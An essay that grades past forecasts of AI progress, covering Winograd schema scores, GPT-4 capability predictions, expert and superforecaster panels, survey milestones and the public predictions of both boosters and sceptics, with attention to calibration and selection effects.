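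deBoer reasonably complains that someone who says AI will transform the economy in five years can enjoy the attention now, and few listeners will check then. His example is Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by some point between June and September 2025. deBoer says that this prediction failed and that journalists still treat Amodei as an authority. TBPN Digest's summary adds a story from 1998, when a distinguished geneticist told deBoer's high school class that the Human Genome Project would eliminate the job of doctor within ten years.

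A bet signed today gives some evidence of what the two sides believe, but it gives none about the economy of 2029 until 2029. A large stake can show that a bettor is sincere without making them better informed.

Still, deBoer relies on forecasts too. He writes that "tomorrow will be mostly like today" is always the safest assumption, which is itself a prediction, and he was prepared to back it with $5,000. It is often a good prediction over short periods. But a student choosing a profession has to assume something about the job market ten years from now, and has to choose before the evidence of AI's effects arrives.

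## How the answers about Winograd schemas, dishwashers and GPT-4 turned out

The two years the panel was asked about ended long ago, and GPT-4 has been released. The Winograd answer is the easiest to check because researchers kept publishing scores.

The latest result when the panel met came from a 2016 contest. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that six systems entered and that the best got 58% of the 60 questions right, which fits the panellist's "between 50 and 60%". The questions, which the organisers used as a qualifying round, were pronoun puzzles from books, newspapers and magazines, and not quite Winograd schemas. On the standard collection of 273 schema sentences, the winner's method scored 52.8%, barely better than chance.

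The table tracks the best scores on those 273 sentences. Most come from *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues, 2020). The last column estimates *k*, the share of sentences that a system worked out rather than guessed, from the earlier formula, score = (1 + *k*)/2.

| Date | Method | Score | Share worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | The contest winner's neural network | 52.8% | 6% |
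| June 2018 | Ten language models voting together | 61.5% | 23% |
| Later in 2018 | Fourteen language models voting together | 63.7% | 27% |
| *January 2019* | *The panellist's two years end* | | |
| February 2019 | GPT-2, OpenAI's language model | 70.7% | 41% |
| May 2019 | BERT, Google's language model, with extra training | 72.5% | 45% |
| November 2019 | RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, trained on thousands of similar sentences | 90.1% | 80% |

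The forecast held, as the best score at the deadline was about 64%, 16 points below the lower of the panellist's two figures. Even that score somewhat overstated the models' ability. Trinh and Le (2018), in *A Simple Method for Commonsense Reasoning*, had replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn and used their language models to determine which sentence was more probable. Other researchers then found that this worked mainly on 37 easy sentences in which one candidate goes naturally with the rest of the sentence, as a roof goes with "repaired". The models also often gave inconsistent answers when the two candidates swapped places.

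The 70% result that made the forecast look doubtful in 2017 was probably weak evidence against it. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* treats the result as a breakthrough. The figure and date match a test of a neural network built by the group that had won the contest. The group ran that test on 70 schemas it had picked by hand because they depended on cause and effect. Its next system is in the first row of the table.

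### A comfortable margin in points, a thin one in time

The forecast was correct by a margin of 16 points. By mid-2019, however, a system had scored 89% on WNLI, another set of test questions built from Winograd schemas. That November, less than a year after the forecast's deadline, a system passed 90% on the original collection, so the panellist would have been wrong if the forecast had covered three years.

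The technology for much of this progress already existed when the two years ended. BERT came out in 2018. On WNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, it at first did no better than a program that always gives the most common answer. That program scores 65.1%, which is higher than any real system had managed on the 273 sentences by the deadline. *A Surprisingly Robust Trick for Winograd Schema Challenge* (2019) reports that BERT's WNLI score rose to 74.7% after researchers turned each question back into a choice between two nouns and trained the model on more pronoun examples. Before the end of 2019, another group combined BERT with a second method and reached 89% on WNLI, but only 75% on the original collection.

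If someone had found these methods a few months sooner, the forecast would have been wrong for one collection and right for the other, and the panellist never said which collection counted. Anyone who repeated the forecast in October 2017, when Yudkowsky published his essay, would have had this problem two years later.

Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who designed the challenge, had made a bolder negative forecast with no end date. They wrote in 2012 that clever tricks based on word order or other features of words "will not work", because the sentences come in pairs. In the 2020 review, Davis, Morgenstern and their co-authors say plainly that this prediction was false.

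Some outsiders did better. In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter emailed Davis that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force techniques and no understanding. Two months later another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart graduate student with the right resources could probably solve it. Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built what he and his colleagues call the first system to do much better than chance. Hofstadter and Hovy gave no dates, so their warnings would not have helped the panellist choose a safe horizon.

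### Why Metaculus gave up on its question

Metaculus's 2018 question asked whether a second running of the contest would show significant progress. The question closed on 10 February 2018, around the time that the organisers had planned to hold the next round. They cancelled that round because no entrant looked likely to come close to the prize, and the 2016 contest was the only one held. The cancellation is almost certainly why Metaculus resolved the question as ambiguous that June.

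The site could have resolved the question from published scores. The best score on the 273 sentences was still 52.8% when the question closed, which would be hard to call significant progress. If the site had resolved the question as "no", the forecasters' 33% would have given them a Brier penalty of 0.11, a decent result.

Cancellations like this also make sceptics' records look worse than they should, because some of their correct forecasts are never counted. The organisers called the contest off because progress was slow, which voided the question even though the sceptical answer was right. If progress had been fast, the contest would probably have gone ahead and the optimists would have scored points.

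The later question on the 2019/2020 contest had the same flaw. Metaculus let people keep forecasting until May 2020, and by then they could have read that RoBERTa had reached 90.1%. That may be why their median forecast, 88.7%, was so close.

### The dishwasher

Nobody kept a series of scores for robots and dishes, so the other panellist's answer depends more on how one reads it.

The claim held on the strict version, ten loads in three unfamiliar homes, because no robot had publicly done anything close to that by January 2019. It also seems to have held on the middle reading, a single load in an unfamiliar home. On the loosest reading, it may have been false even when the panellist made it, because robotics laboratories were already showing machines that moved a few sturdy cups and plates around purpose-built kitchens. I doubt that many people in the audience understood it that way, so I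 would count the answer as correct.

By 2026 the answer under the loosest reading was no longer in doubt. In January of that year Figure, a humanoid robot company, published a video of one of its robots unloading and reloading a dishwasher. The company said the robot worked without human control. The company's own video can't settle the middle reading, because it doesn't show any failed attempts or how much the robot had practiced in that kitchen. No one appears to have run an independent test like the strict one.

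The dishwasher answer was therefore much more cautious than the Winograd one, at least on the strict reading, under which it may still be true more than seven years after the deadline. Under the question's rules, the panellist who gave it should probably have named something easier.

### Fifteen forecasts about GPT-4

The readers who answered *What's the Least Impressive Thing GPT-4 Won't be Able to Do* in August 2022 often gave probabilities, and some of them came back to test their claims around the time of GPT-4's release in March 2023. Several of the tests used Bing Chat, a Microsoft assistant that ran on a version of GPT-4. In the table, "failed" means the model did what the forecaster had said it wouldn't do, and "open" means nobody in the thread ran a conclusive test. The table converts odds, such as 4:1, to percentages.

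| GPT-4 won't be able to... | Confidence | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give today's date | 90%, soon cut to 80% | Failed | OpenAI included the date in the model's instructions, and the forecaster conceded |
| Make a non-obvious, reasoned point about chess with longer pawn moves | 70% | Failed | Bing Chat explained why passed pawns would be stronger |
| Reverse short strings of text | 65% | Failed | Bing Chat got three test prompts right, and the forecaster conceded |
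| Write limericks that reliably rhyme and scan | 80% | Held | The forecaster's own trials |
| Reply within about a second on a home gaming computer | Over 99% | Almost certainly held | OpenAI never released the model for people to run themselves |
| Tell what a picture made of text characters (ASCII art) shows | About 85% | Unclear | Right very roughly 20% of the time |
| Solve a maze drawn in text characters | 97% | Open | The forecaster tried it but gave no verdict |
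| Beat the forecaster, a weak player, at chess | 92% | Open | No game |
| Learn an unseen board game as complex as chess as well as a human beginner | About 90% | Open | No full test, but GPT-4 did badly at simpler games |
| Count how often a word occurs in a sentence, beyond single digits | Over 60% | Open | Readers tried only five occurrences |
| Play a game like Battleship consistently well | Over 75% | Open | No test |
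| Play such a game without invalid or useless moves | Over 50% | Open | No test |
| Add up the values of all the letters on a page | Over 60% | Open | No test |
| Suggest a promising way to improve itself in ten attempts | 95% | Open | No AI researcher judged its ideas |
| Explain how to fit a car's reversing camera as well as a knowledgeable person | 80% | Open | Readers tried only GPT-3 |

The date forecast failed because OpenAI wrote the date into the text that the model receives before the user's question. This change has little to do with intelligence and is simpler than adding web search. Another reader had immediately pointed out that a rival company's model could already search the web, so the forecast was a bet that OpenAI would not add an obviously useful feature. The forecaster then cut the probability from 90% to 80%.

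The chess forecast already looked doubtful before GPT-4 existed. The task was to comment on a variant in which a pawn can move up to six squares on its first move. The comment had to be not immediately obvious and come with a plausible reason. One reader gave the task to GPT-3, which at first offered only the near-tautology that pawns become more powerful. It gave a much better answer after the reader added an explanation of why that would not count.

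Readers tested the word-counting forecast by giving Bing Chat and ChatGPT a sentence about lice and mice in which "all" occurs five times. This did not address the forecast, because the forecaster had made an exception for single-digit counts. When somebody asked how reliable Bing Chat was with bigger numbers, nobody answered.

### The calibration of the forecasts that can be judged

Testing has clearly settled four of the fifteen forecasts: those about the date, the chess variant, the reversed strings and the limericks. Their stated probabilities average 76%, so about three of the four should have held if the forecasters were well calibrated, but only the limerick forecast did. The average Brier penalty is 0.44, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. If the four probabilities had been right and the claims independent, the chance of at most one holding would have been about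 4%.

I wouldn't conclude much from what looks like serious overconfidence, because the four are not a fair sample. It is quicker to show that an AI can do something than that it can't, and people are more likely to post surprising successes than failures. Forecasts that AI would be unable to do something were therefore more likely to get a verdict if they were wrong.

The fifteen probabilities on the full list add up to 11.9 (taking "over 60%" as 60%, and so on), so about three forecasts should fail, and three have failed so far. If all the open and unclear ones hold, the group will have been right on 12 of 15, or 80%, with an average confidence of 79%. If the open ones fail at the same rate as the four with verdicts, the group will have been badly overconfident. We can't tell from the thread which is closer to the truth, though it would be surprising if every open forecast held, since one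 of them was given little more than an even chance.

Current models would easily prove several of these forecasts wrong. Leading assistants can now write and run short programs, and a one-line program can reverse a string, count how often a word appears or count the letters on a page. This doesn't show what the models could do without such tools, which is what some of the forecasters had in mind.

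### The answer that nostalgebraist kept back

The blogger nostalgebraist read the same thread and was tempted to answer "Morse code". In *gpt-4 prediction*, a post from late 2022, he explains that this seemed as safe a guess as any, because reading Morse code is an unimpressive skill and no GPT model had been able to do it, including ChatGPT, which he had tested.

He stopped because, although he expected some larger GPT model to learn Morse code, he had no reason to think it would take one larger than GPT-4. Researchers studying how language models improve with size had found few patterns that a forecaster could use. Models improve smoothly on some tasks, but on others they score zero until they reach a certain size and then suddenly succeed. The order in which they learn tasks also doesn't match how hard people find them. For example, GPT-3 became a skilled translator at a smaller size than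 it needed for fairly simple arithmetic.

He also thought that being right or wrong about Morse code would imply nothing about him or GPT-4. With enough people guessing, someone would guess right by luck and gain an undeserved reputation for insight.

I think "nothing" is too strong, since we could learn something about a forecaster from a long run of such answers, even if not from a single one. But he had good reason to hold back, because "no earlier model could do it" was also the main argument for predicting that GPT-4 wouldn't reverse strings, and that forecast was wrong.

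He predicted instead that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful, and that for at least a year businesses would use it for roughly the same kinds and amounts of work as GPT-3. He deliberately left this vague, but he added one check. OpenAI was expecting dramatic revenue growth in 2023 and especially in 2024, and he wrote that, a few edge cases aside, either OpenAI's projection or his own prediction would come true, but not both. OpenAI's revenue did grow dramatically, so by his own test he was wrong. His prediction was about something much more important than Morse code, and a single public number was enough to judge it.

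### How much help the model gets

One reader in the 2022 thread forecast that GPT-4 would get the middle digits wrong when multiplying five-digit numbers, even if it worked step by step. Another put the chance of failure at close to 50%. In the earlier thread, *What will GPT-4 be incapable of?*, a participant had extrapolated from GPT-3's scores and estimated that a model would need about 400 trillion parameters to do such multiplications accurately, more than 2,000 times as many as GPT-3 had.

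After the release, somebody asked GPT-4 to work out 12,345 × 13,579 step by step, and it got the answer wrong. Another reader then split the job into three prompts. The first told GPT-4 to multiply the second number by each digit of the first. The second told it to check those results and add the right number of zeros to each, and the third told it to add them up one at a time. GPT-4 then got the correct answer, 167,632,755.

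The forecast was wrong if taken literally. But a person who already knew long multiplication had organised the work, and one correct answer doesn't show that the method is reliable. Whether GPT-4 "could multiply" in March 2023 depends on how much of that help one credits to the model.

Reports of failure also involve searching for prompts. *GPT-4 Doesn't Figure Things Out, It Already Knows Them*, which describes tests from early April 2023, openly reports that it generally took one to three tries, with changes to the prompt between them, to get a good example of a given point. That is a modest amount of selection, but people looking for weaknesses and people looking for strengths can still both find good examples in the same model.

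Professional researchers have the same difficulty. *Precise Task Formalization Matters in Winograd Schema Evaluations* (2020) lists BERT-based systems that scored from 60% to 74%, depending on how their makers posed the questions and what extra training they gave the model.

### Reliability and the judges

If a model succeeds only some of the time, a forecast that it will be unable to do a task is hard to grade unless the forecast says how often it must succeed. The ASCII art forecaster thought GPT-4 would be unable to tell what a figure showed. GPT-4 turned out to be fairly good at very simple figures and almost always wrong about complex ones, which the forecaster called better than predicted but far from perfect. The forecast was right only if "unable" means that the model can't do the task reliably, rather than that it never succeeds.

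The verdict on the limerick forecast depended on the word "reliably". Bing Chat wrote one limerick that the forecaster thought was lovely and scanned well enough. After reading several more from GPT-4, the forecaster decided that the limericks didn't scan reliably and claimed a win. The forecaster was judging their own prediction, and other people might have been more lenient.

Some tasks have no agreed right answer. One reader proposed showing GPT-4 a friendly café review that mentions in passing that the place is "entirely full of bees", and asking it to write the next one. The reader thought that a person would surely bring up the bees and that GPT-4 would not. GPT-4 wrote four more reviews, and all but the first mentioned the bees. The forecast was correct for the next review, but it underestimated the model, which could evidently pick up on the bees. Other readers doubted that a person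 would mention them, since the original review sounds like a joke.

The judges also made mistakes. The ASCII art forecaster mistyped the 20% result, and another reader took it to mean 40 out of 50. In a different test, someone gave GPT-4 a game with four pebbles on a two-by-two grid. Players take turns to remove one pebble or two neighbouring ones, and whoever takes the last pebble wins. GPT-4 wrongly said that the first player could force a win. Later another reader announced that GPT-4 "solves it fine now" and posted an answer with the same mistake. A third person pointed out that the second player can always win. If the first player takes one pebble, the second takes the one diagonally opposite, and if the first player takes two, the second takes the other two.

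### Two scores for one model

The amount of software around a model can matter as much as the prompt. The person who forecast that GPT-4 wouldn't solve text mazes allowed a program to run it on several prompts in a row, as long as the maze-solving logic "lived in GPT-4 and not the wrapper". Another reader argued that GPT-4 would do much better at ASCII art if a program first turned the text into an image and passed that to a vision system. The combined system could then do the task even though the language model was no smarter.

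The same problem can arise in a formal test. In an invented example, researchers test a model on unfamiliar computer games, much as the board game forecast would require. They use two harnesses, the programs that show a model the game and carry out its moves. The model scores 60% on a standard harness that the researchers use for every company's models. It scores 95% on a harness that the model's maker designed to manage what the model keeps in view.

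A forecast that no AI would score above 90% on this test by that date would have been right by 30 points with the standard harness and wrong with the other.

The standard score is better for comparing models, because otherwise a company could gain an advantage through better supporting software. But Yudkowsky's question to the panel covered every method. The 95% should count for a forecast of that kind, since it shows that somebody had found a way. The 60% would be the right score for a forecast about what the model can do without its maker's help.

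## How well calibrated short-range AI forecasts have been

The fifteen forecasts about GPT-4 came from one forum thread, and testing clearly settled only four of them. Few larger sets of forecasts exist. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the RAND Corporation, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's weaknesses. In most of the larger sets, an organiser chose the questions and everyone answered the same ones, so the forecasters didn't have to search for an extreme case. Their answers depend more on their judgment about the next year or two.

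### Intervals that cannot all be right

In *You should forecast the future of AI* (2024), Nicholas Carlini, who studies the security of machine learning, put about 30 questions to the readers of his website. He asked for a probability on half of them and a 90% interval on the rest. One question was what share of the contestants in a well-known programming competition an off-the-shelf AI system would beat. An "AI system" could search the web or run its own programs as long as no human helped, which avoids most arguments about outside aids.

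The questions ask about 2027 and 2030, so none had come due when Carlini (2025) reviewed the answers in *AI forecasting retrospective*, but he could already tell that people were overconfident. On the programming question, at least half of the 90% intervals will miss the outcome, because no possible outcome lies inside more than half of them. He reports similar overconfidence on all the questions.

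Suppose three people give 90% confidence intervals of 10–30%, 40–60% and 70–90%. We know before the outcome that at most one of them can be right. In general, let *f*(*x*) be the share of intervals that contain *x*, which is also the share of the group that is right if the outcome is *x*. If the group is calibrated, *f* should average 90% at the outcomes of many questions, which is impossible if *f* never rises above 50%. Some individuals may still be well calibrated, but this test can't identify them.

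We can estimate how much the readers disagreed if we assume that all the intervals are equally wide and that each person's uncertainty and the intervals' midpoints both follow bell curves. If even the outcome that falls inside the most intervals is inside only half of them, the standard deviation of the midpoints must be about 2.4 times that of each person's forecast. Disagreement between people then makes up about 86% of the total variance, and people's stated uncertainty makes up the other 14%.

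Experts seem to do better on this test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The variation in their forecasts comes in roughly equal parts from disagreement between experts and from each expert's own uncertainty. Under the same bell-curve model, up to 90% of their intervals could then contain the outcome. The experts could therefore be calibrated, but most of them will still miss the outcome if the whole panel errs in the same direction.

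### A survey about 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mainly through X and its newsletter, to forecast AI progress over the following year. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI published the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. The last column of the table divides the actual rise by the rise the median forecaster expected, so a figure above 100% means the median forecast was too low.

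| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome | Actual rise ÷ forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, open-ended machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
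| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | 15% |

The benchmark forecasts look good for a field that moves this fast, though a little less good than Epoch's summary suggests. Epoch called the OSWorld forecast fairly close based on an outcome of 66.3%, but that figure was later corrected to 72.6%, which doubled the error. The RE-Bench outcome covers only five of the seven tasks. Around the time of the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. The organisers updated the starting values several weeks after the survey opened, so some respondents knew about much of the year's rise before they answered.

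Respondents did worst on revenue. Many seem to have expected it to double or triple, and the starting figure was out of date, since it was OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch puts the true figure at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Tripling that would give $19.2 billion, still far below the outcome, as revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three, so the medians have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category.

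People with short timelines forecast about as well as people with longer ones. Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores. The others did very slightly better overall, but the difference was not statistically significant. Nine in ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so even the group with longer timelines probably included few people as sceptical as deBoer or Marcus.

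### The tournament and the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022 with 169 people. Some were experts in a relevant field, and others were "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the exercise's 172 questions that had resolved by 2025. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

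| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the IMO, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If each benchmark figure is the probability a group gave to a score at least as high as the actual one, a calibrated group's figures should average about 50% over many questions. Across the three benchmarks, the superforecasters' figures average 12% and the experts' 30%. The three benchmark results and the IMO result all depend on the same few years of progress in language models, so they are closer to one big surprise than to four separate ones. Still, a superforecaster in 2022 could have wrongly answered a challenge question with "no AI will reach gold-medal standard at the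 IMO by 2025" while being 97% confident in it.

The forecasters already had evidence that they could underestimate AI progress. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores for mid-2022. The median forecast for MATH was about 13%, and the best model reached about 50%. On MMLU the forecast was 57% and the result was about 67%. But progress was slower than forecast on a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberately misleading pictures.

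People in the 2022 tournament overestimated progress in carbon capture, so they were not generally pessimistic about technology. They expected machines to capture 0.3 to 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups failed to beat a rule that assumed nothing would change. The Institute attributes this to many of the questions being about unlikely events or slow trends. It also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and how likely they thought various long-run catastrophes were.

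The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, LEAP, has made the same kind of error more recently. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a survey from 20 November to 20 December 2025 that asked what the best score would be on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 turned out to have scored 33%.

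That miss is large in percentage terms but depends on very few problems. A reader pointed out under the post that the hard set contained only 15, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The median forecast of 14% is about two problems. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one, so GPT-5.2 added two to the total. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives the best score at the end of 2025 as 53%, which would be eight out of 15 if that set was the same size.

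Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined the panel in August 2025. He had argued that March that AGI might well arrive by 2030, and readers had accused him of repeating company hype, so he had some reason to welcome the finding that nearly everybody was too cautious. But he includes his own errors. He forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel expected. AI had already reached 40% by the end of 2025, and 94% by September 2026.

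Most panellists also expected that by the end of 2026 AI would have an 80% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person about three hours. AI reached that level in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but it was already $100 billion in July, according to Epoch's data.

Todd attributes his early errors partly to how he extended trends. Progress had sped up in 2024, but in early 2025 it was unclear whether that would last, so he often split the difference between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that on some curves a rise from 2% to 4% represents as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. If a score doubles each year, someone who sees it go from 2% to 4% and adds another two points will forecast 6% when the result will be 8%.

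Scoring forecasts before their deadline tends to reveal underestimates first. A record score can't go down, so a forecast of 14% for the end of 2026 is proved too low as soon as one model scores 33%, while a forecast of 90% can't be proved too high until the year is over. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies may turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a miss in October. The panel's low forecasts on programming and mathematics will remain wrong, though the full list of errors could look less one-sided in January 2027.

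### The 2016 milestones

The oldest large set of forecasts is the AI Impacts survey of 2016, which included 32 specific milestones. Scott Alexander graded it in Asterisk in 2023 by comparing the median date for each milestone with the year in which AI achieved it. He judged that the surveyed researchers had been too early on six milestones and too late on six. They had expected AI to write a good high school history essay in 2023 and to play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2019, and Alexander counted both forecasts as exactly right.

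Another person graded the same list in early 2023 and found that ten milestones had been achieved, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21 (lower is better), slightly better than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The score would have been 0.26 if the researchers had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected it to arrive 1.5 times as fast.

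The small advantage over a 50% forecast depends on a few disputed verdicts. The second grader didn't accept that AI could write a good history essay, partly because a teacher had given two ChatGPT essays 9 out of 20 or less. He first counted StarCraft as achieved but changed his mind when a reader showed that the best human players could still win. Changing one verdict on a forecast made at 90% changes the average penalty over 32 milestones by 0.8/32, or 0.025, so two such changes would remove the advantage. He calculated that counting one more milestone as achieved would have raised the penalty to 0.24.

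AI Impacts repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts were much worse. By Alexander's count, nine milestones came earlier than the median forecast and none came on time or later. AI reached eight of the nine before the date by which the researchers had given it a 10% chance of doing so. AI had already reached some of the milestones when the researchers answered, which may have confused them. But ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, met five more, which had median forecasts of four to ten years.

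Alexander suspects that people often answer with a number of years that sounds suitable, such as five for something fairly hard, regardless of the year in which they answer. Between the two surveys, the typical milestone date moved back by three years, although six years had passed. If he is right, the 2016 researchers may have done well partly because "about six years" happened to be a good answer then. Their answers also differed widely when AI Impacts changed the wording of a question, which is hard to reconcile with a firm view. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the first repeat of a question from LEAP's opening survey, so researchers can now look for the same habit there.

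The assessment of the 2016 survey's forecasts could still change. Nine milestones with median dates of 2026 were still unmet when Alexander wrote, including assembling any Lego set, winning a 5-kilometre race and writing a Top 40 song. The second person to grade the forecasts thought that AI had missed the Angry Birds milestone mostly because no laboratory had seriously tried, and the survey had asked only what would be feasible.

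### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has produced the largest apparent errors. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven Millennium Prize problems. According to Todd, the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of these, 12 years later than the same survey's date for machines doing every task.

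In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations that describe how fluids flow. In October it published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the same model. Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI says the results without such proofs could contain errors.

Mathematicians have not yet formally validated the Navier–Stokes result, and Todd says this could take several years. The Clay Institute considers an award only after a solution has been published for at least two years and mathematicians have generally accepted it. A Lean proof gives strong evidence that a theorem follows from its formal statement, but people still have to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result is important.

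Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. This is good evidence that mathematicians find AI useful, but it doesn't show whether any particular proof is correct.

The 2024 forecast's median of 2054 still left some chance of an earlier date. If the chance is constant each year, an even chance over 30 years corresponds to about 4% in the 21 months between the survey and the announcement. The Navier–Stokes proof, if it holds up, would therefore be a large surprise but would not make the forecast unreasonable, because events to which a calibrated group assigns a 4% chance should happen about once in 25 times.

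LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts an easier version of the question between 18 August and 15 September 2025: how likely was AI to solve or "substantially assist" in solving a Millennium problem? Murphy and colleagues report a median answer of 60% by 2040, which works out at about 6% in the first year on the same assumption. Todd's own estimate was 7% by the end of 2027. Even if the Navier–Stokes proof fails, 2054 looks late for AI to begin solving open problems, though the question about a Millennium problem would remain unresolved.

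### Predictions that people notice

The panels have expected too little progress in AI, but a different set of forecasters has mostly expected too much. Jessica Taylor, who writes on LessWrong as jessicata, collects notable public predictions about AI each year and grades those that have come due. By the end of 2025 she had graded 11 predictions about that year and judged that eight overestimated progress.

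Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Another forecaster expected a score of 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, but the high score Taylor cites was 37.2%. Taylor judged Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code "False in the relevant sense", though readers argued about whether he had meant lines of code. Gary Marcus was right that no single system that year would manage more than four of the tasks from his bet with Brundage. Taylor herself made the one clear underestimate when she predicted that language models would fail a word puzzle.

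Taylor warns that she uses a convenience sample, and that people who make notable near-term predictions are more likely than others to expect impressive AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website that tracks the loudest public predictions, gives a similar result from only five settled forecasts. The prediction of an IMO gold medal came true, and the other four overestimated AI progress. Several predictions appear on both lists, so the website adds little independent evidence.

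Outspoken sceptics have also forecast badly. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, the programmer Dan Luu checked the forecasts of Zitron, a writer and podcaster whom he calls the most widely cited AI sceptic he has seen. Zitron described Meta as "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew by 22% in 2025. He also said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that the company should fire its chief executive, but Gemini reached 750 million.

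Tsai (2026), in *Ed Zitron’s AI Predictions*, quotes two more entries from Luu's list. Zitron thought that the AI programming tool company Cursor could not plausibly sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst by the second quarter of 2026. According to Pixel Envy's *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron’s Predictions Been?*, the failures Luu documents run up to November 2025, and most later predictions were untestable or had not yet come due.

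Luu's method has limits, several of which he admits. He asked ChatGPT to list Zitron's predictions without favouring right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to and removed claims that nobody could test. He graded the rest alone and expected to have made mistakes. A reader quoted by Tsai thinks Zitron is right about some larger questions, such as whether AI companies can earn enough to meet their spending commitments, which the failures above do not settle.

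Luu also discarded claims that were almost certain to be true, such as Zitron's claim that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money. Counting such claims can hide a very bad record. Ten failed forecasts made with near certainty have an average Brier penalty of almost 1. Adding 90 claims that nobody could doubt lowers the average to about 0.1, which looks much better than the score for answering 50% to everything.

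Luu thinks Zitron's wording on some failed forecasts implies at least 99.9999% confidence. Zitron gave no number, and people exaggerate for effect. But even at 99% confidence, a calibrated forecaster would seldom be wrong more than once in a few dozen claims.

### Who speaks and what gets measured

Panels can underestimate AI progress while famous predictions overestimate it, because the two samples come from different parts of the same range of opinion. Suppose 1,000 people forecast next year's score on a test, and their forecasts follow a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 20 points. If the real score is 60%, about 84% of them expected too little, and the median forecast in a survey will be too low. But if only the boldest 5% attract attention, the public will hear only forecasts of 73% or more, which are all too high. The most dismissive 5% forecast 7% or less,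 so a collection of sceptics' predictions will contain much larger errors in the other direction.

The numbers are invented, but real groups differ in this way. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of LEAP forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were warning about. Todd concludes that those leaders were only slightly too optimistic, and that things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

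Yes-or-no scoring counts that kind of delay as a complete failure. One prediction in Taylor's collection gave a 60% chance that a model from OpenAI's "o" series would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, and she rightly marked it false. If the Navier–Stokes proof holds, a later OpenAI model solved one about nine months after the deadline, while the researchers' median was off by nearly 28 years. The failed prediction would therefore have been more useful than the median to someone deciding how soon to prepare for such AI.

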